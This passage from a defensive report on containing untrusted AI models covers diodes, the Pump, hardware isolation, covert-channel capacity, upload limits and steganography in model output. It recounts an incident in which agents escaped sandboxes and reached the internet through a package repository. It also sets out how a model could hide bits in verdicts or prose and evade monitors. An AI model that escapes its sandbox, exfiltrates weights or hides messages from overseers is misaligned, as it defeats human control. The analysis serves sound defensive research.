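Kang and Moskowitz proposed the Pump as a compromise. It sits between Low and High and has three parts. A trusted component facing Low accepts messages and acknowledges them. A buffer stores the messages in order. A trusted component facing High delivers them and waits for High's acknowledgements, which never pass directly to Low.

The Pump measures how long High took to acknowledge its last *m* messages and calculates the average, H̄. It then delays its acknowledgements to Low so that Low's average wait, L̄, is about the same:

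L̄ ≈ H̄.

If Low waited longer than this, High would often have nothing to read, wasting capacity. If Low waited less, it would send messages faster than High removed them and fill the buffer. Matching the averages keeps the buffer from staying full, so High has less direct control over any single acknowledgement.

The Pump also makes each delay random. It adds a delay whose average is

Ā = H̄ − O − pS̄,

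where O is the fixed time needed to process a message, p is the probability that the buffer is full, and S̄ is the average extra wait when it is. The last two terms account for time that Low already spends waiting. If the result is zero or negative, the Pump uses a small positive value instead.

Kang and Moskowitz chose an exponential distribution for the random delay, which makes short delays common but sets no upper limit. If the delay had a known maximum, any longer wait would prove that High had caused it. A working system would need a cut-off so that Low didn't wait forever, but designers could set it very high.

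The Pump can also recover from a crash if it keeps its buffer in permanent storage and numbers each message. If the system fails after the Pump has stored a message but before Low has received the acknowledgement, Low sends the message again. The Pump recognises the number and acknowledges the message without storing a second copy.

Some information still gets back to Low, because High can change the average by working faster or slower. This takes many messages, and Kang and Moskowitz calculated that a larger buffer lowers the rate of leakage. Their paper analyzed the Pump mathematically and left simulations and a working version for later. The Pump must also be trustworthy, because it is the only component that can send anything to Low.

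The code-checking system can avoid most of this problem because it works in batches. A trusted intake server could receive and acknowledge all 10,000 files before the model starts, so the timing of the acknowledgements could not depend on what the model did in that call. The operators would have to clear the server between batches, or an earlier call might affect the server's response times. A Pump is more useful when the model reads a continuous stream at its own pace.

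### Isolation for AI workloads

The Pump protects one connection, but a model that shares a processor or memory with other software can also affect that software's timing. Two recent proposals move the controls onto separate hardware.

In *IOValve*, Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) built a system for customers who process confidential data on rented cloud machines and don't trust the software that does the processing. It uses a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. The card is the machine's only network connection and blocks all traffic except to destinations the customer has approved. The main computer cannot access the card's memory.

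The card sends encrypted packets of the same size at fixed intervals, using dummy packets when there is no data to send. Someone watching the network therefore sees the same pattern whether the machine is busy or idle. The card also collects data from the main computer on its own schedule, so the untrusted software cannot decide when a packet leaves.

To test this separation, the researchers overloaded the main computer's memory. With an ordinary set-up, the average network delay rose by 44%, from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, enough for an observer to detect. When the network traffic used only the card's memory, the delay barely changed, from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. These tests measured memory separation alone, without the added protection of fixed-interval packets.

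The slowdown depended heavily on the task. Fine-tuning two Llama 3 models (training them further on new data) took 2.1% to 4.1% longer. When the smaller model answered prompts in batches, its output rate fell by 1.4% at the most efficient batch size and by up to 8.5% at others. Network throughput fell much more, by 16.8% to 39.1% in a test of large and small transfers. Fine-tuning slowed much less than the network because the machines spent far more time calculating than communicating.

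Those figures come from two machines with one older graphics processor each, and the batch test did not save and reuse earlier calculations, as is usual. Both choices slow computation relative to networking, so a faster system might lose a larger share of its speed. Lee and colleagues also consider the design less suitable for chatbots, because the length of a conversation is hard to predict and every packet would need room for long messages.

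IOValve hides information from people watching the network, but it delivers the model's full output to the approved recipient. It also isn't designed to ensure that the computation is correct. An operator worried about scheming would still need a guard at the receiving end, because a hidden message inside an encrypted packet would arrive intact.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) goes further and proposes redesigning the computer itself. A hypervisor is software that runs other software in isolation and controls what it can reach. Ordinary hypervisors often share processor cores with the programs they supervise, which creates timing channels. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no physical connection that would let the model read the hypervisor's memory.

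The model would request use of the network, a disk or a graphics processor by writing to a small shared area of memory. A hypervisor core would inspect each request and carry it out only if it was reasonable. The hypervisor could also pause the model, examine its memory and clear temporary data from its processor cores, where the model might otherwise hide information for later.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the standard level the model can communicate through monitored connections, so the design is not one-way by default. The third level cuts off all connections but keeps the model running for inspection, and the last destroys the hardware. Any three of seven administrators could tighten the restrictions, but relaxing them would take five.

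Guillotine would need new processors, and Mickens and colleagues present no prototype or measurements. Sending every request to a graphics processor through the hypervisor could be slow. Guillotine also still needs monitoring, because it relies on a separate detector to recognise misbehaviour and trigger the stricter levels. Its physical separation would be more useful to an operator who kept most connections closed from the start.

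### Would an import-only store have stopped the OpenAI incident?

Suppose OpenAI's staff had selected the packages in advance, copied them in through a diode and given each run its own read-only copy, instead of running a shared package repository. OpenAI did not test this setup, so the answers below are inferences from its account.

| Step in the incident | Effect of an import-only store | Reason |
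|---|---|---|
| Leaving messages in files and folder names | Removes it | Agents have nowhere shared to write |
| Reaching the internet through the repository | Removes it | The store has no outgoing connection |
| Replacing a trusted software image with an altered one | Removes it | Agents cannot change what other runs receive |
| Taking administrator control of the repository | Removes it | Each run has files to read and no shared server to take over |
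| Reaching the internet through the separate web cache | Leaves it open | The cache is a different service |
| Taking control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Leaves it open | The weakness is outside the store |
| Using exposed Hugging Face credentials | Leaves it open if agents have another route out | The credentials were already on the internet |

The best evidence that the store would have mattered comes from 9 July. An agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out only by exploiting the package repository. With an import-only store, it would have needed another way out.

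The web cache could have been that path. When agents in an unrelated workload used it to write to Hugging Face in May, they also set up a relay there to reach other sites. An agent with the same access in July could have tried this without touching the package store. An import-only store would therefore have blocked the route the July agents took to Hugging Face, but it would not have ruled out an attack.

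The answers also depend on each run having a private copy. If all the runs had shared one server, agents might have found a flaw in its software and turned it back into a message board. A diode on the import path would still have kept that server from sending anything out, if it had no other connections.

An import-only store might also have given agents more reasons to look for a way around it. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when expected tools or internet access were unavailable. Staff cannot predict every package a task will need, but they could reduce agents' reasons to probe by testing tasks in advance and giving agents a permitted way to report that a task is impossible. In the code-checking system, one of the 16 verdicts could be used for such reports.

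### What direction cannot do

A diode passes true and false statements alike, and it cannot distinguish an ordinary list of verdicts from one that contains a hidden message. A guard can check only properties that a rule can describe, such as the length of a file or the values in it. It can confirm that "no flaw found" is a permitted verdict, but somebody has to examine the code to find out whether it really has no flaw.

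## Calculating how much can still leak

Even with a diode and a guard in place, the code-checking system releases 10,000 verdicts per run, and the untrusted model chooses every one. The operators can't stop that flow without giving up the verdicts, so they need to know how much information it can carry and which secrets would fit. The tools for calculating this come from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to work out how fast a noisy link could carry messages.

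### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory measures a message by how surprising it is. A message with probability P(x) has a surprise of −log₂ P(x) bits. A message that was certain to arrive has none, and one that had a 1 in 16 chance has 4 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all the messages a sender might choose:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

If the model used all 16 verdicts equally often, each would carry 4 bits. An honest checker would probably be more predictable. If it returned "no flaw found" for 95% of files and spread the rest evenly over the other 15 verdicts, each verdict would carry about 0.48 bits on average.

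Noise may prevent the receiver from seeing exactly what the sender sent. If X is the message sent and Y the message received, the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the receiver has seen Y. Mutual information is the part that gets through:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

A sender usually can't control the noise but can choose how often to use each message. Capacity per use is the most mutual information that any such choice achieves:

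Cᵤ = max I(X;Y).

The verdict channel can carry up to 4 bits per file, even if honest verdicts would carry only 0.48 bits. Operators should plan around the 4-bit maximum, because a scheming model doesn't have to choose its verdicts the way an honest checker would.

Some messages also take longer to send than others. To get a rate per unit of time, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, divide by the average sending time, E(T), and then look for the best choice:

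Cₜ = max [I(X;Y) / E(T)].

Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, applied these ideas to whole computer systems. He treated the system as a channel from user X to user Y, and everything that other users did as noise. In his example, a machine stores a 0 or a 1, and any input from anyone flips it. If Y knows how many times the other users have flipped it, X can send one bit each time Y looks. If Y doesn't know, and the number is equally likely to be odd or even, X can send nothing. In general, if q is the probability that the number is even,

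C = 1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. At q = 0.9, the capacity is about 0.53 bits per look.

The same machine can therefore have any capacity from zero to one bit, depending on what the analyst assumes about the other users. In the code-checking system, the other users may be further calls to the same model, and the receiver might be able to predict their behavior, so the safe assumption is that they add no noise.

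Millen also proved that if X does not interfere with Y under the noninterference test, and X's inputs are independent of everyone else's, then the mutual information is zero. The reverse is not true, because in the flipping machine X interferes with Y but no information gets through when the other users are unpredictable enough.

### A channel made of delays

Kang and Moskowitz calculated how much information a Trojan horse in High could send to Low by varying how long Low waits for each acknowledgement, if an ordinary buffer, rather than the Pump, connected the two systems.

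Suppose the shortest possible wait is *a* ticks of the clock and the only other option is 2*a* ticks. Let N(k) be the number of different sequences of waits that last exactly k ticks. Each sequence ends with either a short wait or a long one, so

N(k) = N(k − a) + N(k − 2a).

When a = 1, this produces the Fibonacci numbers: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After 10 ticks there are 89 possible sequences, enough to carry about 6.5 bits. In the long run the count grows by a constant factor, y, every *a* ticks. Substituting y^(k/a) for N(k) gives

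y² = y + 1, so y = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618.

The capacity is the logarithm of the number of sequences, divided by the time they take:

C = (1/a) log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.694/a bits per tick.

The formula for Cₜ gives the same answer and helps explain it. If High uses both waits equally often, it sends 1 bit every 1.5*a* ticks on average, a rate of 0.667/*a* bits per tick. If it uses the short wait about 62% of the time, each wait carries 0.96 bits, but the average wait falls to 1.38*a* ticks, so the rate rises to 0.694/*a*.

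Adding a third option of 3*a* ticks raises the capacity further, to about 0.879/*a*, and the capacity approaches 1/*a* as the number of options grows. A sender won't wait forever for an acknowledgement, so Kang and Moskowitz treat 1/*a* as a worst-case limit. If *a* is 10 milliseconds, two delays can carry about 69 bits per second, and the limit is 100.

### The Orange Book thresholds

In 1985, the US Department of Defense published criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. They include *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which sets three thresholds for judging whether a covert channel is too fast for a system to be called secure. The table shows how long a channel at each threshold would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key and a terabyte of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

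| Rate | Meaning in the guideline | Time to leak the key | Time to leak the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most uses | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | Administrators should be able to audit anything faster, where possible | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |

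The guideline's upper threshold was 100 bits per second because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it. The lower threshold was there because slow channels were often deeply embedded in a system's design, and narrowing them could slow the system for legitimate users. Auditing was a compromise that let administrators look for serious leaks without slowing the system.

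Neither reason depends on the size of the secret. The thresholds make sense for large collections of documents, but a channel that is usually acceptable under the guideline could leak an encryption key within minutes.

### Why capacity is not enough

Capacity describes what a channel can do over a very long time, so it can be misleading when the secret is short. Moskowitz and Kang give an extreme example. A noiseless channel sends one bit per use, but each use takes twice as long as the last: 1 tick, then 2, then 4, then 8. After n uses it has sent n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. Its capacity is the limit of

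n / (2ⁿ − 1)

as n grows, which is zero. However, the first 4 bits arrive perfectly in 15 ticks. At one tick per millisecond, 20 bits would take about 17 minutes.

In another of their examples, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and then only noise. Its capacity is also zero. A model could leak a short password through such a channel without raising the long-run average.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion, which sets a limit using three numbers:

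- n, the length of the message in bits;
- τ, the time in which it must not get out;
- ρ, the accuracy with which it arrives.

They meant it to supplement capacity. They left the numbers to the people responsible for each system, who would set tighter limits where the system required stricter secrecy.

The accuracy threshold is easy to set wrongly. A copy of a 256-bit key with 5 wrong bits is 98% accurate and won't decrypt anything as it stands. But there are only about 8.8 billion ways to choose which 5 bits are wrong, and a computer can try them all. A 99% threshold would therefore give a key little protection, although it might be reasonable for a compressed file that a few errors would ruin.

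### Chances of guessing and gain functions

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures leaks by how much they help an adversary. Its simplest measure considers an adversary who gets one guess at a secret, S. Before the leak, the best guess succeeds with probability

V(S) = max P(s).

After seeing an output Y, the adversary can make a better guess, which succeeds with an average probability of V(S|Y). Min-entropy leakage is the improvement, expressed in bits:

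L = log₂ [V(S|Y) / V(S)].

Two systems with the same mutual information can differ greatly in this measure. For example, suppose each system holds a random 256-bit key. The first always reveals 32 bits of it, while the second reveals the entire key one time in eight and otherwise nothing. Both leak 32 bits of mutual information. An adversary facing the first system must still guess 224 bits, which is infeasible. An adversary facing the second has a 1 in 8 chance of getting the whole key, and the min-entropy leakage is 253 bits.

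Some adversaries don't need the whole secret. A gain function, g(w, s), states how much an adversary gains by taking action w when the secret is s. The best expected gain before the leak is

V_g(S) = max over w of Σ P(s) g(w, s).

After the leak, the adversary can choose a different action for each output. The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio of the new expected gain to the old one.

Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 source files contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The attacker needs log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to identify that file. A competitor who wants to copy the product would gain almost nothing from the same bits. The operators of an untrusted model don't know which of these gain functions applies, or whether the model's aim resembles either.

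If the system can produce only M different outputs, a leak can multiply the adversary's expected gain by at most M, because each output contributes at most the original expected gain to the new total. The leakage is therefore at most log₂ M bits for any gain function that is never negative.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues prove a closely related result in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). If a filter lets through M different responses, the chance of recovering a random n-bit secret from one response is at most M/2ⁿ. A single verdict has 16 possible values, so for a 256-bit key the chance is at most 1 in 2²⁵². Sixty-four verdicts have 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations, so the limit reaches 1 and offers no protection.

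This is the best argument for giving a model a bit budget, a limit on the total information it may send out over a stated period. With a budget of b bits, the model's output can multiply an adversary's chance of guessing something by at most 2ᵇ, whatever the model's aims. But if that chance is already 1 in 16, even 4 bits could be enough to make a correct guess certain.

### Counting the bits in 10,000 verdicts

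The calculation for the code-checking system is short:

4 bits × 10,000 files = 40,000 bits per run.

That is 5 kilobytes, enough for 156 encryption keys of 256 bits each. If a run takes a day, the average rate is 0.46 bits per second, which is usually acceptable under the Orange Book.

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so stealing it through the same channel would take 200 million runs. At one run per hour, that is about 23,000 years.

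Running calls in parallel shortens this time. The possible outputs of separate calls multiply, so k calls that may each send b bits can together send kb bits. A thousand copies of the code checker could send a terabyte in 23 years, and 100,000 copies in about 12 weeks. These are worst cases in which no two calls send the same part of the weights. Calls that could not coordinate might send many of the same parts.

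A limit on each call is therefore not enough to protect a short secret. If the operators cut every call's output to 40 bits, seven calls could still carry a 256-bit key. The budget should be set for each secret and cover every call that can read it, including reruns, as well as the smaller channels in the inventory. If a batch could leave at any second within an hour, the choice of second would add almost 12 bits. That hardly matters next to 40,000 bits, but it would add nearly a third to a 40-bit budget.

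Changing the form of the answer can reduce the leak more than trimming the list of verdicts. Suppose the model names only the 20 files that most need a human reviewer. If it can list them in any order, the answer can carry about 266 bits, slightly more than the key. If the guard sorts the names alphabetically, the order carries no information and the total falls to about 205 bits.

Even 205 bits is too many, because an adversary who learned that much of the key would have only 51 bits left to guess, which a well-equipped attacker could do. A sorted list of 11 files carries about 121 bits and leaves 135 unknown, which is too many to guess. A second run on the same files could leak most of those remaining bits. It would be simpler to keep encryption keys out of the source files, though the operators can't remove every short secret from code they want the model to check.

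### Upload limits and stolen weights

Model weights are much easier to protect than smaller secrets by limiting how many bits can leave, because weights are so large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in 2024, proposes capping the total data that leaves the servers where a model runs. If the cap is smaller than the weights, an attacker cannot send them out over the network even after taking complete control of those servers. Anthropic listed controls on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for model weights in a May 2025 security report.

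But customers also need the model's answers. The proposal's main argument is that a company's best model probably won't write vastly more text than its weights could hold, because if customers used it that heavily, the company would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Also, much of the text a model processes is input, which never has to leave.

Redwood Research illustrated this with an estimate for GPT-6, which did not exist at the time. It assumed that the weights would take up 10¹⁴ bytes and that the model would write a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of 8 billion people. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would total about 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

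The estimate depends on extreme compression. The company would keep a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, on both sides of the barrier. The weaker model would predict each token, and the system would send only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token to which the weaker model gave a 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits, by the same formula that defines surprise. In a small experiment, Redwood Research got below 1 bit per token but thought it unlikely that compression would reach 0.1 without further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably.

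Redwood Research estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could relatively cheaply force attackers to break into the building. It estimated a 60% chance that a weaker claim is true, that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence.

More recent figures suggest that an upload limit alone would not delay theft for long. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap just large enough to serve customers would therefore let an attacker steal the model in about a day. A commenter pointed out that using all of that capacity would leave none for customers, and somebody would notice. The post accepts this and presents the cap mainly as a way to slow an attacker down until staff can respond.

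The accompanying paper, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), tested how far compression could lower the cap. An ordinary language model compressed chatbot replies to 18% of their original size, and versions tuned to particular topics reached 9%. On mathematics and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answer more concisely reduced the size to about 3%.

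In another experiment, Anthropic's small Haiku model attempted a problem, asked the stronger Opus model 10 yes-or-no questions, and then revised its answer, so Opus sent at most 10 bits. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, this fixed 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Haiku did almost as well on several tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work. Opus could also see the correct answers, which it couldn't in normal use. Still, the experiment shows that a few bits can be very useful to a receiver that already knows a lot.

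Attackers can also compress the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open model to a sixteenth of its size. After further training, it lost only 1.6% accuracy on a standard knowledge test. Companies need compressed models to work immediately, but a thief has time to repair the damage from compression. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better, and put the plausible range at 16 to 100 times. For the code checker, that would cut the 200 million runs to between 2 million and 12.5 million.

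Compression also gives defenders less time to notice a theft. Suppose monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting a theft on any given day. A theft that takes 200 days would succeed about 13% of the time. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would shorten the theft to 12.5 days and raise its chance of success to 88%.

Companies can slow theft further by checking that servers are returning what the model wrote. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues rerun a random sample of responses on a trusted machine with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. On one model, this left an attacker with less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

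A slow enough leak can still escape this kind of check. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an improved detector against an attacker who knew the seed. On one model, the detector missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000, about the length of a long article.

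Both checks assume that an intruder has altered the server's output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues exclude the case in which the model itself reveals its weights. If a scheming model chose its words to carry a message, a trusted copy would make the same choices and the two outputs would match. An upload limit is more robust here because it restricts the number of bits sent, whether an intruder or the model chose them.

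### Tolerating a few kilobits per second

Defenders can accept leaks that would be disastrous elsewhere if the secret is large enough. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, considers how countries might verify an international agreement on AI. In its scenario, the owner of a data centre lets inspectors monitor the network cables but may try to evade monitoring by sending data through radio, sound or the power supply.

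MIRI argues that inspectors could tolerate a few thousand bits per second of such hidden traffic. At 5,000 bits per second, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take more than three years. That rate would also be useless for training a model across several sites in the usual way, and nearly useless for secretly running one.

The rate that a physical channel can carry depends on its bandwidth, B, the range of frequencies available, and its signal-to-noise ratio, SNR:

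C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

Moskowitz and Kang criticised the Orange Book for using "bandwidth" to mean capacity, and this formula shows the difference. A channel can have an enormous bandwidth and almost no capacity if the noise is much stronger than the signal. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, inspectors would have to keep the signal more than a million times weaker than the noise. MIRI reports that some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than that, and jammers could add noise.

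Aiming for zero leakage would be much harder. Published experiments have sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall using radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, and 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel using sound. MIRI estimates that parts for its less demanding design would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks of computers, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and is based on three weeks of research without a prototype.

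Brown and colleagues' results make the three-year figure look less reassuring, because the same weights, compressed by a factor of 16, would leak in 81 days. A limit based on the size of the weights also doesn't protect smaller secrets. The rate MIRI tolerates is 50 times what the Orange Book called high, and at that rate all 40,000 bits from a run of the code checker would leak in eight seconds.

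MIRI's argument also assumes what it calls a covert adversary, one that loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. A government that has signed a treaty might fit that description, but an untrusted model fits only if its operators are willing to stop using it after a single detection. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents using a forbidden channel but let the evaluation continue.

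## Hidden messages inside permitted output

A bit budget limits how much the code checker can send, but it doesn't show how much of that output could be a hidden message from the model. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside output that looks ordinary. The answer the operators asked for is well suited to this because the guard has to let it through. It can also leak more information than any other part of the system. A model that explains its verdicts in prose makes thousands of small choices of wording, and nobody can tell which of them were necessary.

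### Choices that nobody can call wrong

A model can hide information wherever its operators would accept more than one answer. The limit of log₂ M bits applies here too, where M is the number of acceptable answers. The model can therefore hide a great deal in a paragraph, but nothing in a sum with one right answer, provided that somebody checks it.

Even the 16 verdicts can carry a hidden message. Suppose that for 500 of the 10,000 files, "probable memory error" and "send to a human reviewer" would be equally reasonable. The model could encode one bit in each of those choices and so send 500 bits, almost two 256-bit encryption keys, without returning a verdict that a reviewer would reject.

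When some answers are more common than others, a model can hide no more information than the entropy of its output, which is lower than the limit calculated from the number of possible answers. Rinberg and colleagues use this rule to limit how much information about a model's weights could be stolen. To avoid suspicion, a model also has to give each answer about as often as an honest model would. The honest code checker described earlier produced 0.48 bits per verdict, so a model that matched its verdict frequencies could hide at most 4,800 bits in a run. It could reach the full 40,000 bits only by using all 16 verdicts equally often, and operators who expected "no flaw found" for 95% of files would notice that at once.

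### What makes a hidden message undetectable

The standard picture of steganography comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 described two prisoners planning an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden stops the letters if anything looks odd, so the prisoners have to hide the existence of their plan as well as its content. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) credit Christian Cachin with the first information-theoretic definition of security for this problem, published in 1998.

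Cachin compared two probability distributions. P_C describes innocent messages, and P_S describes messages that hide something. The relative entropy between them measures how different they are:

D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

A scheme is ε-secure if this number is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero. The number limits how well any observer can detect hidden messages. If a warden never raises a false alarm, it misses a hidden message with probability at least 2⁻ᵋ. At ε = 0.1, that probability is at least 93%.

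Small differences add up when the messages are independent. If each of 10,000 explanations had a relative entropy of 0.001 bits, the total would be 10 bits, and the guaranteed chance of missing the whole set would fall to about one in a thousand. If a model used all 16 verdicts equally often, the relative entropy would be 4 − 0.48 = 3.52 bits per verdict.

In theory, a model's text can hide a message with perfect security, meaning that the text has exactly the same statistics as text without a message. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each token, and an encrypted message can replace them because it looks random to anyone without the key. A test of the text alone can then do no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues compare six methods with mathematical security guarantees and find that four leave the distribution of text unchanged. A second definition of security, from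 Hopper and colleagues in 2002, requires only that observers with limited computing power can't tell the two kinds of text apart.

These results assume that the sender and receiver cooperate closely. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) write in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that the two must agree on how to hide and recover the message. For undetectable messages, they also need the same sampling settings and some form of key. Yan and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which both sides run the same language model on the same prompt, and even small differences in their calculations can garble the message.

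Several of these conditions are hard to meet from inside the code-checking system. The prompt contains a secret source file that an outside receiver wouldn't have, although some newer methods don't need the two sides to have the same access. The operators' software, not the model, makes the random draws. A sealed network prevents the model from agreeing on a key with anyone after the work begins, though copies of one model might settle on conventions without contact.

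The definition also creates a problem for defenders, because it requires them to know what innocent output looks like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for a model's written reasoning. Researchers would have to know which examples hide something before they could collect innocent ones. Text from another model is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies so much between models.

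Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a message allows its readers to do. They give the same text to a suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If I_rec is the improvement in the receiver's performance and I_sen the improvement in the trusted model's, the steganographic gap is

Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

A positive gap suggests that the text contains something only the receiver can use. The test could reveal even a perfectly secure message, because it doesn't depend on how the text looks. The operators of the code checker could run it with a second copy of the untrusted model as the receiver, but not with an unknown outside accomplice. They would also have to guess which task the hidden message was meant to help with.

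### How much ordinary text can carry

Gaure, Koffas and colleagues measured how much choice a language model has as it writes in *L²·M = C² Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (2024). They had Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produce 2,200 responses and recorded its next-token probabilities at about a million points. The average entropy was 1.15 bits per token. It was zero at about 40% of tokens, because the settings left only one possible continuation.

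The researchers then hid random bits in simulated text and ran a statistical test for anything unusual. With about a million tokens to examine, the results began to look normal only when the hidden rate fell below 0.5 bits per token, and they still weren't entirely normal at 0.46. The test strongly favored the defender, since it assumed exact knowledge of the model and its settings. But the prompt asked for a humorous story in the style of a Shakespeare play. Explanations of software flaws are probably more predictable, which would leave less room for hidden bits.

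Much higher rates are possible when the hidden message is ordinary prose. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) used a model with 8 billion parameters to hide Reddit posts, each cut to 85 tokens, inside unrelated texts of the same length. They hid each of three posts in 100 different texts. A language model rated all 300 texts at least as probable as some of 1,000 real posts, but usually less probable than the posts they concealed.

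The method works because ordinary prose is predictable. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random-looking string of 32 characters, the result was gibberish. An encryption key is just as random, so a model would have to leak it at the slower rates that Gaure and colleagues measured.

Suppose the operators ask for a 500-token explanation with each verdict. One run then produces 5 million tokens. At one hidden bit per token, that is

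1 bit × 500 tokens × 10,000 files = 5 million bits.

This is 125 times what the verdicts can carry, and enough for more than 19,000 encryption keys. At one run per hour, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 180 years, compared with 23,000 years using the verdicts alone. The table shows how the total changes with the rate.

| Hidden rate | Bits per run | Multiple of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
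| 15 bits per token (any of 32,000 tokens, even if the text is nonsense) | 75 million | 1,875 |
| 1 bit per token | 5 million | 125 |
| 0.5 bits per token | 2.5 million | 62.5 |
| 0.03 bits per token | 150,000 | 3.75 |

One bit per token is a planning figure that a scheming model could exceed. Gaure and colleagues measured how much somebody who controls the random draws could hide. A scheming model doesn't control the draws, but it sets the probabilities and could make them depend on a secret. If the secret completely determined the next word, that word would have zero entropy by this measure, but it could still reveal something to a reader who hadn't seen the secret. The model can't exceed 15 bits per token whatever it does, but that limit is too large to be much use for planning.

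*Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm* (Moskowitz, Chang and Newman, 2002) argues that capacity is the wrong measure for steganography. An ordinary covert channel can keep working after somebody discovers it, but a hidden message has failed once anyone suspects that it exists. The paper proposes judging a hiding method by how much it carries, how easily an observer can detect it and how well it survives changes to the text.

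In measurements from Llama 2, the text had room for 1.15 hidden bits per token, but less than half of that could be used without detection by a careful observer with a million tokens. Hiding gets harder as the record grows. Detecting a deviation of size δ takes roughly 1/δ² tokens, so in a run of 5 million tokens, an imperfect scheme would have to stay within about one part in 2,200 of honest text to go unnoticed. It is still safer for defenders to plan around the full capacity, because a limit on bits holds even if nobody detects anything. An estimate based on detection is valid only if the operators know what honest text from the model looks like, and with an untrusted model they may not.

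### What current models manage on their own

Mathematical schemes of this kind usually run as software. A model without tools has to hide and recover messages just by writing and reading, and models vary greatly in how well they do this.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues tested three small current models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In each of 7,200 responses, a model had to answer an ordinary request while hiding a private message according to one of six rules. The same model then tried to recover the message, and a separate program checked whether the text contained it.

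The program found 168 messages that the models reading the text had missed. In 706 responses, it found the message in a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, which made up 28% of its responses, compared with 1% for Claude and 0.3% for GPT. The researchers identified some of the patterns only after looking at the responses, so those counts are exploratory. As a check, they searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none.

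The models differed even more as readers. Given the same 158 texts and the rule for each, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. When the researchers explained where to look in another set of 72 texts, Claude's score rose from 5 to 57. A monitor may therefore miss a hidden message that a model from another family can read, even if the monitor has most of the skill needed to read it.

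Gemini probably scored high partly by guessing. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in only four. It seems to have recognised a likely word from part of the evidence. A model can't guess an encryption key this way, so success with ordinary words may overstate how well these models could leak one. Larger models may do better, however. The study also doesn't show how often a model would try to hide messages without being asked, because it told its models to do so.

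*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found in a handful of runs that an agent with code tools could build a working, undetectable scheme for hiding messages, while models without tools never agreed on every detail of one. The code checker doesn't need these tools, and this result is a good reason not to give it any.

Models seem to be worse at reasoning in hidden form than at passing a hidden message. *NEST* (2026) cites a 2025 test of 28 ciphers on ten models, which found that the models could reason accurately only in trivial ciphers. This limit offers little protection here, because the model could reason privately and hide only the result.

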